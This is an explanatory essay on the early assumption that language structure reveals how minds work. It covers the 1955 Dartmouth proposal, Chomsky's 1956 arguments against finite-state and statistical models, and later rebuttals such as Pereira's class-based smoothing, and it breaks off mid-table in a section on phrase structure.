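# The early AI assumption that language structure reveals how minds work, and its effect on natural language processing

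## What is the claim that language structure reveals the mind?

In the mid-1950s several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) and of cognitive science, the study of the mind through psychology, linguistics and computing, took human language as a guide to human thinking. John McCarthy, the mathematician who gave AI its name, speculated in 1955 that a large part of thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Noam Chomsky, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1956 that the structure of sentences is evidence of a system of rules that speakers must know. Both ideas influenced natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing concerned with analysing, translating and generating text in human languages. Until the 1990s most NLP researchers wrote linguistic rules into their programs by hand. Today's large language models learn from text instead,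 and their success has reopened the question of how much the founders got right.

### What "structure" means

Take the sentence "the dog chased the cat". A grammar, in the technical sense, is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language and what structure each one has. Six rules are enough here, if the arrow means "may consist of":

- sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase
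- noun phrase → article + noun
- verb phrase → verb + noun phrase
- article → the
- noun → dog, or cat
- verb → chased

Anyone who starts from "sentence" and keeps replacing the left side of a rule with its right side can arrive at this tree:

```
sentence
├── noun phrase
│   ├── article: the
│   └── noun: dog
└── verb phrase
    ├── verb: chased
    └── noun phrase
        ├── article: the
        └── noun: cat
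```

Linguists call this nesting of phrases the sentence's phrase structure. Substitution shows that the grouping is not arbitrary. A speaker can replace "the cat" with "it" and still have a sentence, but cannot replace "chased the" with any single word.

The six rules yield only four sentences, among them "the dog chased the dog". Adding a rule that lets a noun phrase consist of two noun phrases joined by "and" makes the number of possible sentences infinite, because the rule can apply to its own results. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky described this with a phrase from the nineteenth-century scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who said that a language "makes infinite use of finite means". Humboldt had no exact way to explain how a language does this. Chomsky credited work on the foundations of mathematics in the preceding thirty years with providing one.

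A parser is a program that works in the opposite direction, from the string of words to the tree. With the rules above, it would label "the" an article and "dog" a noun, join them into a noun phrase, do the same for "the cat", join "chased" to the second noun phrase, and then join the remaining pieces into a sentence. Given "dog the cat chased the", it would run out of joins before it formed a sentence. Some strings have more than one tree. In "the dog chased the cat with the ball", either animal may have the ball, so a parser needs another way to choose between the trees.

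### Three claims

The *evidence claim* is that the structure of sentences is evidence about rules or representations in the speaker's mind. English speakers accept "the dog chased the cat" and reject "dog the cat chased the", and they judge new sentences just as readily. According to the evidence claim, they can do this because something in their heads corresponds to a rule like "noun phrase → article + noun", even if they can't state the rule. Chomsky held that speakers could not even potentially become conscious of most of the relevant mental processes, and that their reports about their own knowledge may be wrong.

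The *medium claim* is that thinking itself consists largely of manipulating words or sentence-like symbols by rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sets out the modern version, in which a person who believes that whales are mammals stands in a certain psychological relation to an inner sentence, built from an inner word for whales and an inner word for mammals. If the same person also has an inner sentence meaning that mammals breathe air, a rule that depends only on how the symbols are arranged can produce a third, that whales breathe air. The inner language, which philosophers call Mentalese, resembles spoken language but need not be a language that people speak, whereas McCarthy's speculation was about words.

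The *engineering claim* is that a machine needs an explicit grammar, written by people, to process language well. If so, anyone building an English-to-French translator must start by writing rules like the six above, and many more. This was the natural view within symbolic AI, which builds intelligent programs from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them.

None of these claims implies another. Only the evidence claim would be true if people had a mental grammar but used it just to turn thoughts into speech, the thoughts themselves were more like maps or pictures, and machines learned to translate from large amounts of translated text. The medium claim would be true without the evidence claim if people reasoned in an inner code with its own syntax but strung spoken words together by habit. The engineering claim could still be false in that case. It could also be the only true claim.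 However human minds worked, hand-written rules might be the only workable method if computers were small and machine-readable text was scarce.

A program that learns English from text alone, without being given a grammar, is direct evidence against the engineering claim. It is evidence against the other two claims only with a further argument that people work the way the program does.

Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, which also complicates the evidence claim. Chomsky dealt with this by separating competence, what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) compared knowing a language to knowing arithmetic, which is more than the collection of a person's answers to sums. A mistake in a long multiplication does not mean the person has forgotten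 how to multiply.

The distinction between competence and performance is reasonable, but it makes a proposed grammar harder to refute, because a linguist can always attribute an awkward observation to performance. Chomsky added that a grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". It assigns a tree to "the dog chased the cat" but doesn't specify the steps by which anyone builds or recovers that tree. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that some scholars use the same distinction to argue that today's AI systems only capture patterns of usage and are therefore irrelevant to linguistic theory, but argues that this dismissal may be premature.

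### How Whorf's thesis differs

A more famous thesis about language and thought came from Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist who studied Hopi and other Native American languages. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) wrote that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages". He proposed a "new principle of relativity", under which observers of the same physical evidence will form the same picture of the universe only if their linguistic backgrounds are similar or can somehow be calibrated. He was rejecting the common-sense view that thought comes first, follows a logic everybody shares, and is then expressed in one language or another.

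English has a noun for lightning, though lightning lasts only an instant. According to Whorf, Hopi classifies events by how long they last, so lightning, a wave and a flame have to be verbs, while a cloud lasts just long enough to be a noun. In Nootka, a language of Vancouver Island, Whorf found no division between nouns and verbs, and speakers refer to a house by saying something like "it houses".

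Whorf's thesis is that a person's particular language shapes that person's thought. The evidence claim is that a speaker's sentences are signs of what the speaker knows about the language, which could be true even if Hopi and English speakers thought exactly alike. Chomsky was interested instead in a universal grammar that all languages share. The medium claim could also be true if Whorf were wrong, because Mentalese might be the same in every human being. It comes close to Whorf's thesis only if people think in their native language.

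Whorf's evidence is thinner than his prose suggests. It consists of facts about grammar and vocabulary, with no separate measurement of how Hopi speakers perceive or reason, so he largely assumes the step from grammar to thought. Many writers call the thesis the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after Whorf and the linguist Edward Sapir, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* describes the label as largely infelicitous.

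### The early 1950s

Speaking of rules in the mind was then slightly disreputable in American experimental psychology. The dominant school, behaviourism, went back to John Watson's manifesto *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), which proposed a science of behaviour that would not use the words "consciousness", "mental states" and "mind". Psychologists at the time relied on introspection, in which trained observers reported their own experience. Watson complained that they had no way to settle a disagreement. When a result failed to repeat, they blamed the observer's training, where a physicist would have checked the apparatus. Watson instead wanted laws that would predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response.

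By the early 1940s this programme was dominant at Harvard, where George Miller was a graduate student. Miller (2003) recalls in *The cognitive revolution* that memory had become "learning" and language "verbal behavior", and that a scientist's reputation could depend on how well he translated his ideas into the new jargon. Behaviourists differed somewhat among themselves, and in 1948 Edward Tolman at Berkeley credited rats with "cognitive maps" of their mazes. But an account of language that began with what speakers know conflicted with the prevailing approach.

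Zellig Harris, Chomsky's doctoral supervisor, was a leading figure in structural linguistics, which describes a language as a system of elements and the relations between them. *What company do words keep* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) explains that the linguist takes a corpus, a body of recorded speech or writing, and notes the surroundings in which each element occurs. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in nearly the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. Harris proposed to use such overlaps to work out how words are related in meaning. By the same reasoning, "dog" and "cat" belong to one class, since both can follow "the" and precede "chased".

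Harris wanted this description to be complete "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning", and he kept it independent of psychology as well. He looked for structure in the corpus and left the speaker's mind to others. His approach shows that a linguist could believe firmly in linguistic structure without treating it as evidence about the mind. Harris described a uniform dialect, and his student Chomsky likewise assumed an ideal speaker in a completely homogeneous community. The sociolinguist William Labov later objected that individual New Yorkers were far too inconsistent in their speech for Harris's assumption to hold.

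Engineers, meanwhile, had found a way to describe text without trees. The idea already existed in 1948. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov went through 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and marked each one as a vowel or a consonant. The chance that a letter was a vowel depended on the letter before it. Miller and Chomsky report that 43 per cent of all the letters were vowels, compared with 66 per cent of those that followed a consonant and 13 per cent of those that followed a vowel.

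Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made this the basis of a general theory of sending messages. An engineer who designs a telegraph or telephone system can treat the source of the messages as a device that picks one symbol after another according to probabilities. Shannon wrote that the meaning of the messages is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". To show what probabilities alone can produce, Shannon generated imitation English by picking a word from a book, opening the book at another page, reading until the word appeared again, writing down the word that followed, and then searching for that one. The result began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character".

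Such a procedure amounts to an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the n-1 words before it. Shannon's sample used pairs, so n was 2. More generally, a language model is any system that assigns probabilities to strings of words, and today the term usually means a large neural network trained to predict text. For "the dog chased the cat", a table of word pairs with invented numbers will do:

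| After | comes | with probability |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | the | 0.5 |
| the | dog | 0.2 |
| the | cat | 0.1 |
| dog | chased | 0.1 |
| chased | the | 0.5 |
| cat | (end) | 0.2 |
| cat | chased | 0.1 |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its steps: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. The calculation doesn't use categories such as noun, verb or phrase. It also gives a positive probability, one in two million, to "the dog chased the cat chased the cat", which the six grammar rules cannot produce, because every pair of neighbouring words in that string is in the table. Using more context helps, but the table grows quickly. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full table of pairs has 100 million entries and a full table of triples has a trillion, and Miller and Chomsky objected that reliable estimates would take "a staggering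 amount of text". In 1956 Chomsky took up the separate question of whether a bigger table could ever amount to a grammar.

Shannon concluded from guessing experiments that anyone who speaks a language has, implicitly, "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes one in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each miss, and got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. In a further test, the subject saw 100 letters of text before guessing the next one, and was right at the first attempt in 80 cases out of 100. Like the evidence claim, Shannon's conclusion infers what a speaker knows from text, but with statistics in the place of rules. The experiments cannot decide between the two claims, since by Shannon's own account the guessers drew on grammar as well as on familiar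 words, idioms and clichés.

Behaviourists could accept Shannon's model of language, in which each word acts rather like a stimulus for the next. Miller tried for some years to build a psychology on it but gave up because the probabilities explained little about the mental processes that produced them. Grammatical rules looked more promising to him because they were hypotheses about what lay behind behaviour.

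The first digital computers made such hypotheses easier to take seriously because they were physical machines that followed explicit rules for handling symbols. Their small memories also favoured rules over statistics. According to Miller, the largest computer available in 1956 was an IBM 704 with a core memory of 2,048 machine words. At one entry per machine word, a full table of word pairs for a 45-word vocabulary would have left almost no room for the program.

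## What was said about language and thought at Dartmouth and MIT in 1955 and 1956?

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application dated 31 August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth. They worked from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

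### Thought as the manipulation of words

The second of the application's seven problems, headed "How Can a Computer be Programmed to Use a Language", takes up three sentences. In the first, the four speculate that "a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words" by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture. They do not define either kind of rule. Presumably a rule of reasoning leads to a sentence that must be true if the earlier ones are, and a rule of conjecture leads to a guess worth testing. Given "all owls hunt" and "this bird is an owl", reasoning yields "this bird hunts". Someone who has watched four owls hunt at night may conjecture that all owls hunt at night, and a fifth owl may prove the guess wrong.

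The second sentence applies this to generalization. Forming a generalization means admitting a new word, together with rules by which sentences containing the word "imply and are implied by others". Suppose a thinker has words for owls, cats and stoats but no word "predator". Admitting the word requires at least one rule for concluding that something is a predator (an animal that hunts other animals is a predator) and one for drawing conclusions from that (small animals hide from predators). A thinker who then hears that stoats hunt rabbits can conclude that small animals hide from stoats, without having seen a stoat. This would have appealed to anyone programming a computer, since the machine could reason this way without vision. But the proposal contains no method for deciding which new words are worth admitting, which is the difficult part of generalizing.

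The four conceded in the third sentence that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples. They reported more progress under the next heading, "Neuron Nets", where they named nine researchers and mentioned partial results.

The rules in this passage are rules of inference and do not involve nouns, phrases or word order. The passage is therefore a version of the medium claim and has no bearing on the evidence claim. The heading is an engineering question, but the answer is a speculation about people and does not mention a grammar for the machine.

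### McCarthy's artificial language

The four presented the seven problems jointly, but each also attached his own research plan. Only McCarthy's plan is about language. The 2006 *AI Magazine* reprint of the proposal omits these plans, so its readers miss the fuller argument.

McCarthy proposed to study "the relation of language to intelligence". He started from a model of learning popular at the time, trial and error, in which a machine tries movements and keeps those that succeed. He thought that applying this directly to the link between sensory data and movement would never produce very complicated behaviour. He thought it had to work at a higher level of abstraction, where trial and error often means making conjectures and testing them. A chess player, for instance, does better to test the idea that early queen moves lose time than to try moves at random. People can do this, McCarthy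 wrote, because the mind "apparently uses language as its means of handling complicated phenomena".

English, he went on, has four properties that every formal language then described lacked:

- Arguments in English, with some informal mathematics, can be short.
- English is universal, in that a speaker can define any other language within it and switch to that language where it suits the problem.
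- Speakers can refer to themselves and comment on their own progress with a problem.
- Besides rules of proof, English would have rules of conjecture, if anyone formulated it completely.

The existing formal languages were either lists of instructions for computers or formalized parts of mathematics. Logicians had designed the mathematical ones to be easy to describe and to argue about, and nobody had tried to make formal proofs as short as informal ones. McCarthy wanted an artificial language in which short English statements and arguments would have short counterparts. It would contain notions such as physical object and event, and a computer would use it on problems that require conjecture and self-reference. He hoped that a machine equipped with it could learn to play games well.

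Although McCarthy speculated that people think in words, he did not intend his machine to think in English. He wanted to copy what English lets its speakers do and discard the rest, including, as far as the plan shows, its grammar. That puts him closer to the later idea of Mentalese than the phrase "manipulating words" suggests. His evidence was slight. People plausibly do use language on complicated problems, but they also use diagrams and pencils, and he gave no reason to think that language is what enables them to solve the problems.

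### The other founders' plans

Minsky made the same complaint, that a machine learning by trial and error will get through a complicated environment only in "painfully slow steps" unless it can abstract from what it senses. He proposed a different remedy, in which the machine would also form abstractions of its own actions and pair them with the sensory ones to predict what each action would change. In time it would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions in the model before acting. Its behaviour would seem rather imaginative to an observer. This remedy doesn't require words, so the founding document of AI contains both the medium claim and a rival to it, a few pages apart.

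Rochester also favoured inner models. He took from the psychologist Kenneth Craik the idea that thinking consists of building "little engines inside the brain" that simulate the environment, and he wanted to know how a machine could be original when its stock of engines failed. He used speech, though not grammar, as evidence about the brain. A computer's errors usually produce nonsense, he observed, whereas people who are half asleep, slightly drunk or feverish tend to make errors in speech that almost make sense. He thought the brain might let in randomness in just the right way, and that originality might depend on it.

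Shannon proposed two topics, neither of them language, though his work on the statistics of English might have led him to it. One was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The other was how to design simple brain models together with simple environments. He remarked that people discussing mechanized intelligence often think at once of proving theorems, writing music or playing chess, and he proposed to start with the simple models and work up.

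Later writers have sometimes confused the four. In an article for the workshop's seventieth anniversary, Hertog (2026) quotes McCarthy as hoping to have a model of his machine nearly ready for programming by summer 1956. But Minsky wrote that sentence, and it refers to his machine with the inner model.

The full text of the proposal also includes a list of people interested in the subject, which McCarthy drew up after the workshop. It names George Miller and Peter Elias, an information theorist at MIT. It omits Noam Chomsky, the MIT machine translation researcher Victor Yngve, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organized the first conference on machine translation at MIT in 1952. Distance does not explain these omissions, since six people on the list gave MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics as their address. The translation researchers held their own meetings, the next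 in October 1956. The list is evidence of who was in touch with McCarthy. It can't establish what the missing people thought of AI, but it suggests that those who knew most about sentence structure were not part of his circle.

### Summer at Dartmouth

The foundation granted about half the money. Its director of biological and medical research, Robert Morison, called the project "a modest gamble". Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* is the fullest account of what followed. She worked largely from the notes of her husband Ray, a participant, and acknowledges that her account gives a "Ray's eye view". The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who came, including one who came only as another man's friend. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Between three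 and about eight people attended on a typical day.

The Dartmouth participants never found a common project. On 7 August McCarthy asked the others about working on chess. Minsky was strongly against it and preferred a program for geometry, while Rochester wanted to work through problems from a probability textbook. Language was a side topic. Trenchard More, a student of Rochester's, talked about how machines could understand signs, Oliver Selfridge asked which sentences are close to a question, and Minsky planned to state theorems for his geometry program in "modified English".

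McCarthy did not present his own ideas about reasoning that summer. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he recalled in 2006 that his thoughts on putting common-sense knowledge into mathematical logic were "still too ill formed" and that he needed two more years before he could give a paper. The proposal's speculation about words and rules therefore still had no worked examples when the summer ended.

By McCarthy's account, the stars of the Dartmouth workshop were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came from the Carnegie Institute of Technology for only a few days. They showed a program that proved theorems in logic and compared its output with records of students working on similar problems. The students had to rearrange strings of symbols by given rules and were not expected to understand the logic. Because the task could be done only by following those rules, the comparison gave little evidence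 of how people think when left to themselves.

Minsky changed his approach that summer from neural nets to symbols. He said in 2011 that he was persuaded by Ray Solomonoff's paper on a machine that would learn to predict sequences of symbols, which he remembered as full of "little N-grams". He did not credit linguistics or McCarthy's thesis about language. He was speaking 55 years later, in a conversation among Solomonoff's family and friends. If his memory was accurate, a method somewhat like Shannon's word tables helped turn one of AI's founders into an advocate of symbols.

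### MIT, 11 September 1956

McCarthy planned to bring several of the summer's papers to a symposium on information theory at MIT in September but, according to Solomonoff, missed a deadline. He summarized the workshop there, but the proceedings did not include his summary. Newell, Simon and Rochester took part in both meetings and shared the MIT programme with Chomsky.

According to Miller, Newell and Simon opened the morning of the second day, 11 September, with their logic program, which handled symbols by rules. Rochester and his colleagues followed with an IBM 704 simulation of a net of nerve cells that had no rules for symbols. They used it to test a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who held that cells which are repeatedly active together link up into "assemblies" that can stand for concepts. Rochester had already reported in the 1955 proposal that a first set of experiments forced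 him to revise details of the theory.

Yngve followed with the first of the day's two talks on language. The published version, *Gap analysis and syntax* (Yngve, 1956), describes counting how often gaps of various lengths occur between two chosen words in a text, and comparing the counts with those expected if the words occurred independently. Suppose, for illustration, that "the" makes up 5 per cent of a text. If words were independent, another "the" would directly follow about 5 in every 100 occurrences of "the". In real English the figure is close to zero, so something must keep the two apart. Yngve treated such deviations as clues to the constraints between words. He was looking for structure statistically, using a data-processing machine to do the counting, and he placed the constraints in the language rather than in the speaker.

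Chomsky then contrasted Shannon's theory with a grammar that had transformations, rules that turn one structured sentence into another. Elias, the information theorist who chaired the organizing committee, commented that other linguists had told him language had all the precision of mathematics, but that Chomsky was the first to back up the claim. The praise was for exactness, so a linguist such as Zellig Harris, who kept psychology out of his descriptions, could have earned it equally well.

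The remaining talks were about perception and memory. G. C. Szikali reported experiments on how fast people recognize what they see. Miller discussed how people work around the narrow limits of short-term memory, for example by grouping the digits of a telephone number into a few larger units. John Swets and Theodore Birdsall closed the day with signal-detection theory, which describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present in noise.

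Miller went home convinced that psychologists' experiments, linguists' theories and programs that simulate thinking all belonged to one larger subject, though he called the conviction "more intuitive than rational". He later called the day the moment when cognitive science was conceived. Both the conviction and Elias's comment come from an article Miller published 47 years later, in 2003, and he warned readers that it was a personal account without the scholarship that history requires. The papers themselves are better documented. *7±2 Key Dates in Cognitive Science*, a University at Buffalo summary of a lecture by the historian Margaret Boden, lists those by Newell and Simon, Rochester, Yngve, Chomsky and Miller in a single issue of the radio engineers' journal on information theory.

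### A founding moment or an origin story?

*Cognitive science*, an overview, reports that many commentators date the field to 11 September 1956, and cites Miller for the date. Their agreement adds little if they are all repeating one participant. The idea of a common origin was also useful to Miller. When he learned in 1977 that the Sloan Foundation was considering funding AI, he argued, "shamelessly" by his own description, that AI was only part of a much larger movement, and the foundation went on to fund cognitive science. This is a reason not to rely heavily on his memory of 1956, though it doesn't make that memory false. He also recalled that nobody at the symposium realized anything special had happened.

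Historians have also been wary of the story that a cognitive revolution overthrew behaviourism. According to *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?*, behaviourist research on learning prospered throughout the 1950s, and many of the strands now counted as cognitive science developed side by side with little contact. In *Looking back*, a debate published by the British Psychological Society, Hobbs and Burman (2009) disagreed over the word "revolution". Sandy Hobbs suggested that the revolution may be an origin myth for cognitive psychologists, since psychologists had never stopped studying attention and other mental processes. Jeremy Burman replied that behaviourists in North America had dominated posts, funding and textbooks, and then lost that position. Burman's narrower claim is easier to defend, and it agrees with Miller's remark that only experimental psychologists in the United States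 had really believed behaviourism would work.

Dartmouth's claim to be the birthplace of AI has similar problems. Cordeschi (2007), in *AI Turns Fifty*, found that many of the field's later topics and quarrels had been stated before the workshop. Several came up at a March 1955 symposium on machines that would simulate the brain, where Rochester was on the panel and Minsky joined the discussion. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, describes AI as having begun as a brand under which researchers at a few elite institutions gathered work already under way. McCarthy came close to agreeing. He chose the name "to nail the flag to the mast" and thought the summer's main result was the concept of AI as a branch of science. The name and the circle of acquaintances may have mattered a great deal to the young field, but they did not provide a theory of language.

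Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, takes the strongest opposing view, arguing that language "most fundamentally defines the original ambition of AI work". The 1955 research plan supports this for McCarthy, but the claim is hard to extend to his three colleagues, who proposed in the same document to work on inner models, randomness and unreliable components. Even McCarthy wanted a language for a machine to reason in, which is different from wanting a machine that can hold a conversation.

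In 1955 McCarthy put forward the medium claim as a speculation, and the one sentence he gave to support it includes the word "apparently". Chomsky was also cautious about the evidence claim in September 1956. Most of what he presented concerned the formal properties of grammars, and he added only that this view of structure gives a certain insight into how people use and understand language. Miller made the bolder statement, that rules of grammar are hypotheses about mental processes, in 2003. McCarthy and Chomsky were also talking about different rules. Any grammar of English accepts both "all owls are predators" and "all predators are owls", while McCarthy's rules of reasoning were meant to stop a thinker from inferring the second from the first.

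## How did Chomsky argue from sentences to rules in the mind?

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), the published version of his talk at the MIT symposium, Chomsky treated a grammar as a scientific theory. A linguist starts with a finite collection of observed sentences, and the grammar extends it to an infinite set. For instance, it predicts that "John ate a sandwich" is English and "sandwich a ate John" is not, even if neither occurs in the collection. Chomsky wanted to explain how speakers with limited experience of their language can accept one new string and reject another, whereas Harris had wanted to describe the corpus.

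Chomsky compared three kinds of grammar by asking whether each could produce all the sentences of English and nothing else, whether it was reasonably simple, and whether it was "revealing", meaning that the structures it assigns help explain how people use and understand sentences. Most of the paper is about the first two questions. The evidence claim depends on the third, which he left to a short section at the end.

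### A machine that writes one word at a time

The simplest of the three, a finite-state grammar, amounts to a machine with a finite number of internal states. It begins in a starting state, writes a word each time it moves along a permitted connection, and finishes a sentence when it returns to the start. Its only memory is its current state. Shannon's table of word pairs is such a machine, with the last word as the state and a probability on each move. A machine with a loop can produce infinitely many sentences. For example, a loop that writes "old" and returns to the same state yields "the old man", "the old old man" and so on.

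Chomsky objected that the machine cannot keep track of nested dependencies. By his definition, two positions in a sentence depend on each other if changing the word at the earlier position makes the sentence ungrammatical and a matching change at the later position makes it grammatical again. A *dependency set* is a collection of such pairs within one sentence. No position belongs to more than one pair, and all the earlier members come before any of the later ones. The machine therefore has to choose the words at all the earlier positions before it reaches the first word that depends on one of them.

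The clearest example is in *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, a short report that Chomsky wrote for MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics in the same year. Its toy language has two words, a and b, and every sentence is a string followed by the same string backwards, such as aa, abba or baab. In a six-word sentence, the first half can be any of eight strings, from aaa to bbb, and each requires a different ending, so the machine must be in a different state after each one. If aab and abb led to the same state, the machine could complete abb with baa, the correct ending for aab, and produce abbbaa, which is not a sentence.

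By the same reasoning, m dependencies require at least 2^m states, or 8 for three dependencies, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Since the toy language has no longest sentence, no finite number of states is enough.

Chomsky argued that English has the same property. "If" goes with "then", "either" goes with "or", and "the man" goes with "is" rather than "are", no matter how many words come between them. Those words can include further pairs, as in "if either the dog barks or the cat hisses, then the baby wakes". After "if either", the machine still has to write an "or" and a "then", in that order. After ten such openings, each an "if" or an "either", there are 1,024 possible sequences of closing words, and the machine has to keep track of which one is needed. No rule of English limits the number of openings, so Chomsky concluded that English is not a finite-state language.

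### Is the proof sound?

In *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, Pullum (2011) found several faults in this proof. The 1956 definitions do not support the theorem, and Chomsky changed them for a reprint in 1965. Another toy language, made up of all strings of a's and b's with an even number of b's, shows the flaw. In aaaa, changing the first letter to b makes the string invalid, and then changing the last letter to b repairs it. The same is true of the middle two letters. Longer strings can have dependency sets of any size. Yet a machine with two states can handle this language, because it only has to track whether the number of b's so far is odd or even. The revised definition excludes such cases by requiring every combination of changes among the earlier letters to have its own combination of repairs.

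Pullum also reports that in 1957 Svenonius disputed the figure of 2^m states, arguing that m would be enough. The figure of 2^m is correct for mirror-image strings, as the eight endings show, but too high for a language like ab, aabb, aaabbb, where the machine only has to count. Either figure supports Chomsky's conclusion, which requires only that the number of states grow without limit.

The step from toy languages to English is weaker. "If" can occur without "then", and "either" without "or", as in "if it rains, we leave" and "either will do". A mirror-image pattern inside English also doesn't prove anything about English as a whole, because a machine with a single state can write every possible string of a's and b's, including all the mirror-image ones.

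A better proof starts with a pattern that a finite-state machine can recognize: "the rat", then any number of repetitions of "the cat", then any number of repetitions of "knew", then "died". Among these strings, the English ones contain "the cat" and "knew" equally often, as in "the rat the cat knew died" and "the rat the cat the cat knew knew died". If English were a finite-state language, this set of English strings would be one too. It isn't, because no finite-state machine can compare two counts of unlimited size. But the proof works only if the second example, and all the longer strings built the same way, count as English.

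Many people are not willing to accept that dependencies can nest without limit. Sells, Shieber and Wasow (1991), in *Foundational Issues in Natural Language Processing*, observe that speakers have great difficulty with more than two nested dependencies. Even their most carefully built example with three, which begins "If Pat both sees either Chris or Sandy and talks", is awkward. They add that human memory is finite, so one could argue that every human language must be a finite-state language after all.

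Chomsky had considered this in 1956 and replied that setting a maximum sentence length "would serve no useful purpose". A maximum makes a finite-state grammar possible, since even a list of all the sentences counts as one, but the grammar would be too complex to be of much use. In the mirror-image language, for example, a machine needs more than a million states to handle sentences of up to 40 letters, whereas four rules describe the whole unlimited language: Z → aZa, Z → bZb, Z → aa and Z → bb.

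This is a good reply for linguists, who want a compact description. We learn less from it about speakers, unless their brains also store a compact set of rules and keep the limits on memory separate from those rules. There is some reason to think they do. People can use pencil and paper to work out a sentence they couldn't follow in speech without learning any more English, much as they can work out a multiplication too long to do in their heads.

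### Colorless green ideas

Even if no finite-state machine matches English exactly, longer and longer word tables might come steadily closer. Chomsky had a separate argument against this. He compared two strings:

- colorless green ideas sleep furiously
- furiously sleep ideas green colorless

He thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in the first string had ever occurred together. A table compiled from past text would therefore rule out both strings as equally foreign to English. But English speakers read the first aloud with normal sentence intonation, and the second with a falling tone on each word, like a list. Chomsky concluded that statistical approximation, whatever its other uses, "can shed no light on the problems of grammar".

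Some of the word pairs that Chomsky assumed were new had already appeared in print. Kornai, in *The counterrevolutionary*, a polemic against Chomsky's treatment of statistics, searched Google Books and found "colorless green" in an 1887 article on blowpipe analysis, "ideas sleep" in a book from 1868 and "sleep furiously" in one from 1932. These pairs are so rare that this hardly matters. The more serious mistake was to assume that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything missing from its sample. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that this is true only of models that equate probability with observed frequency, and that Turing and Good's method for reserving some probability for unseen events, a technique known as smoothing, was in print by 1953.

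The simplest smoothing would not have answered Chomsky. If every unseen pair receives the same small probability, the two strings come out about equal, since both consist of unseen pairs of the same five words. Pereira used a model that sorts words into 16 hidden classes:

p(next word | current word) = Σ p(class | current word) × p(next word | class)

To estimate the probability that "ideas" follows "green", the model multiplies the chance of each class after "green" by the chance that this class supplies the word "ideas", then adds the results for all 16 classes. It learns the classes without labels through expectation-maximization, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts both sets of probabilities to make the training text more probable. If "green" often comes before "fields" and "cars", and "ideas" often appears where those nouns do, then "green ideas" gets a reasonable probability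 even if the text never contains it. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model also has only 320,000 probabilities to estimate, compared with 100 million in a full table of word pairs.

Pereira's model, trained on newspaper text, made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. Pullum attributes this to Good and Turing's smoothing, but the difference came from the model's hidden classes. Kornai notes that the corresponding pairs of word classes, such as adjective and noun or verb and adverb, are common. Chomsky already had these categories, so he could have answered his own challenge.

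Pereira thus refuted the claim that no model of this family can tell the two strings apart. But probability is still not a test of grammar, because a long sentence of rare words is less probable than a short jumble of common ones, so no threshold separates English from everything else. Chomsky also argued, more convincingly, in a footnote that for any n, there are ungrammatical strings in which every run of n words is acceptable. One such string begins with "the man who said that", continues with a long enough clause, and ends with "are arriving today". Pereira's model predicts each word from only the word before it, so it cannot detect the mismatch between "man" and "are".

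The argument over the principle continued in 2017, when Lau, Clark and Lappin proposed that the probability of word strings could be the basis of an adequate theory of grammar. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018). For the evidence claim, Pereira's result changes where the categories might come from, since a learner could get something like nouns and verbs from statistics. But the model succeeded because it had internal categories that are absent from the text.

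### Phrases and transformations

Chomsky's second model is phrase structure, in which each rule replaces a single symbol. His example has the same sentence and verb-phrase rules as the small grammar for "the dog chased the cat", but its noun phrases are "the man" and "the book" and its only verb is "took". A derivation applies the rules one at a time:

| Line | Rule applied |
|---|---|
| sentence | (start) |
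| noun phrase + verb phrase | sentence |
| noun phrase + verb + noun phrase | verb phrase |
| the man + verb + noun phrase | noun phrase |
| the man + verb + the book | noun phrase |
| the man + took + the book | verb |

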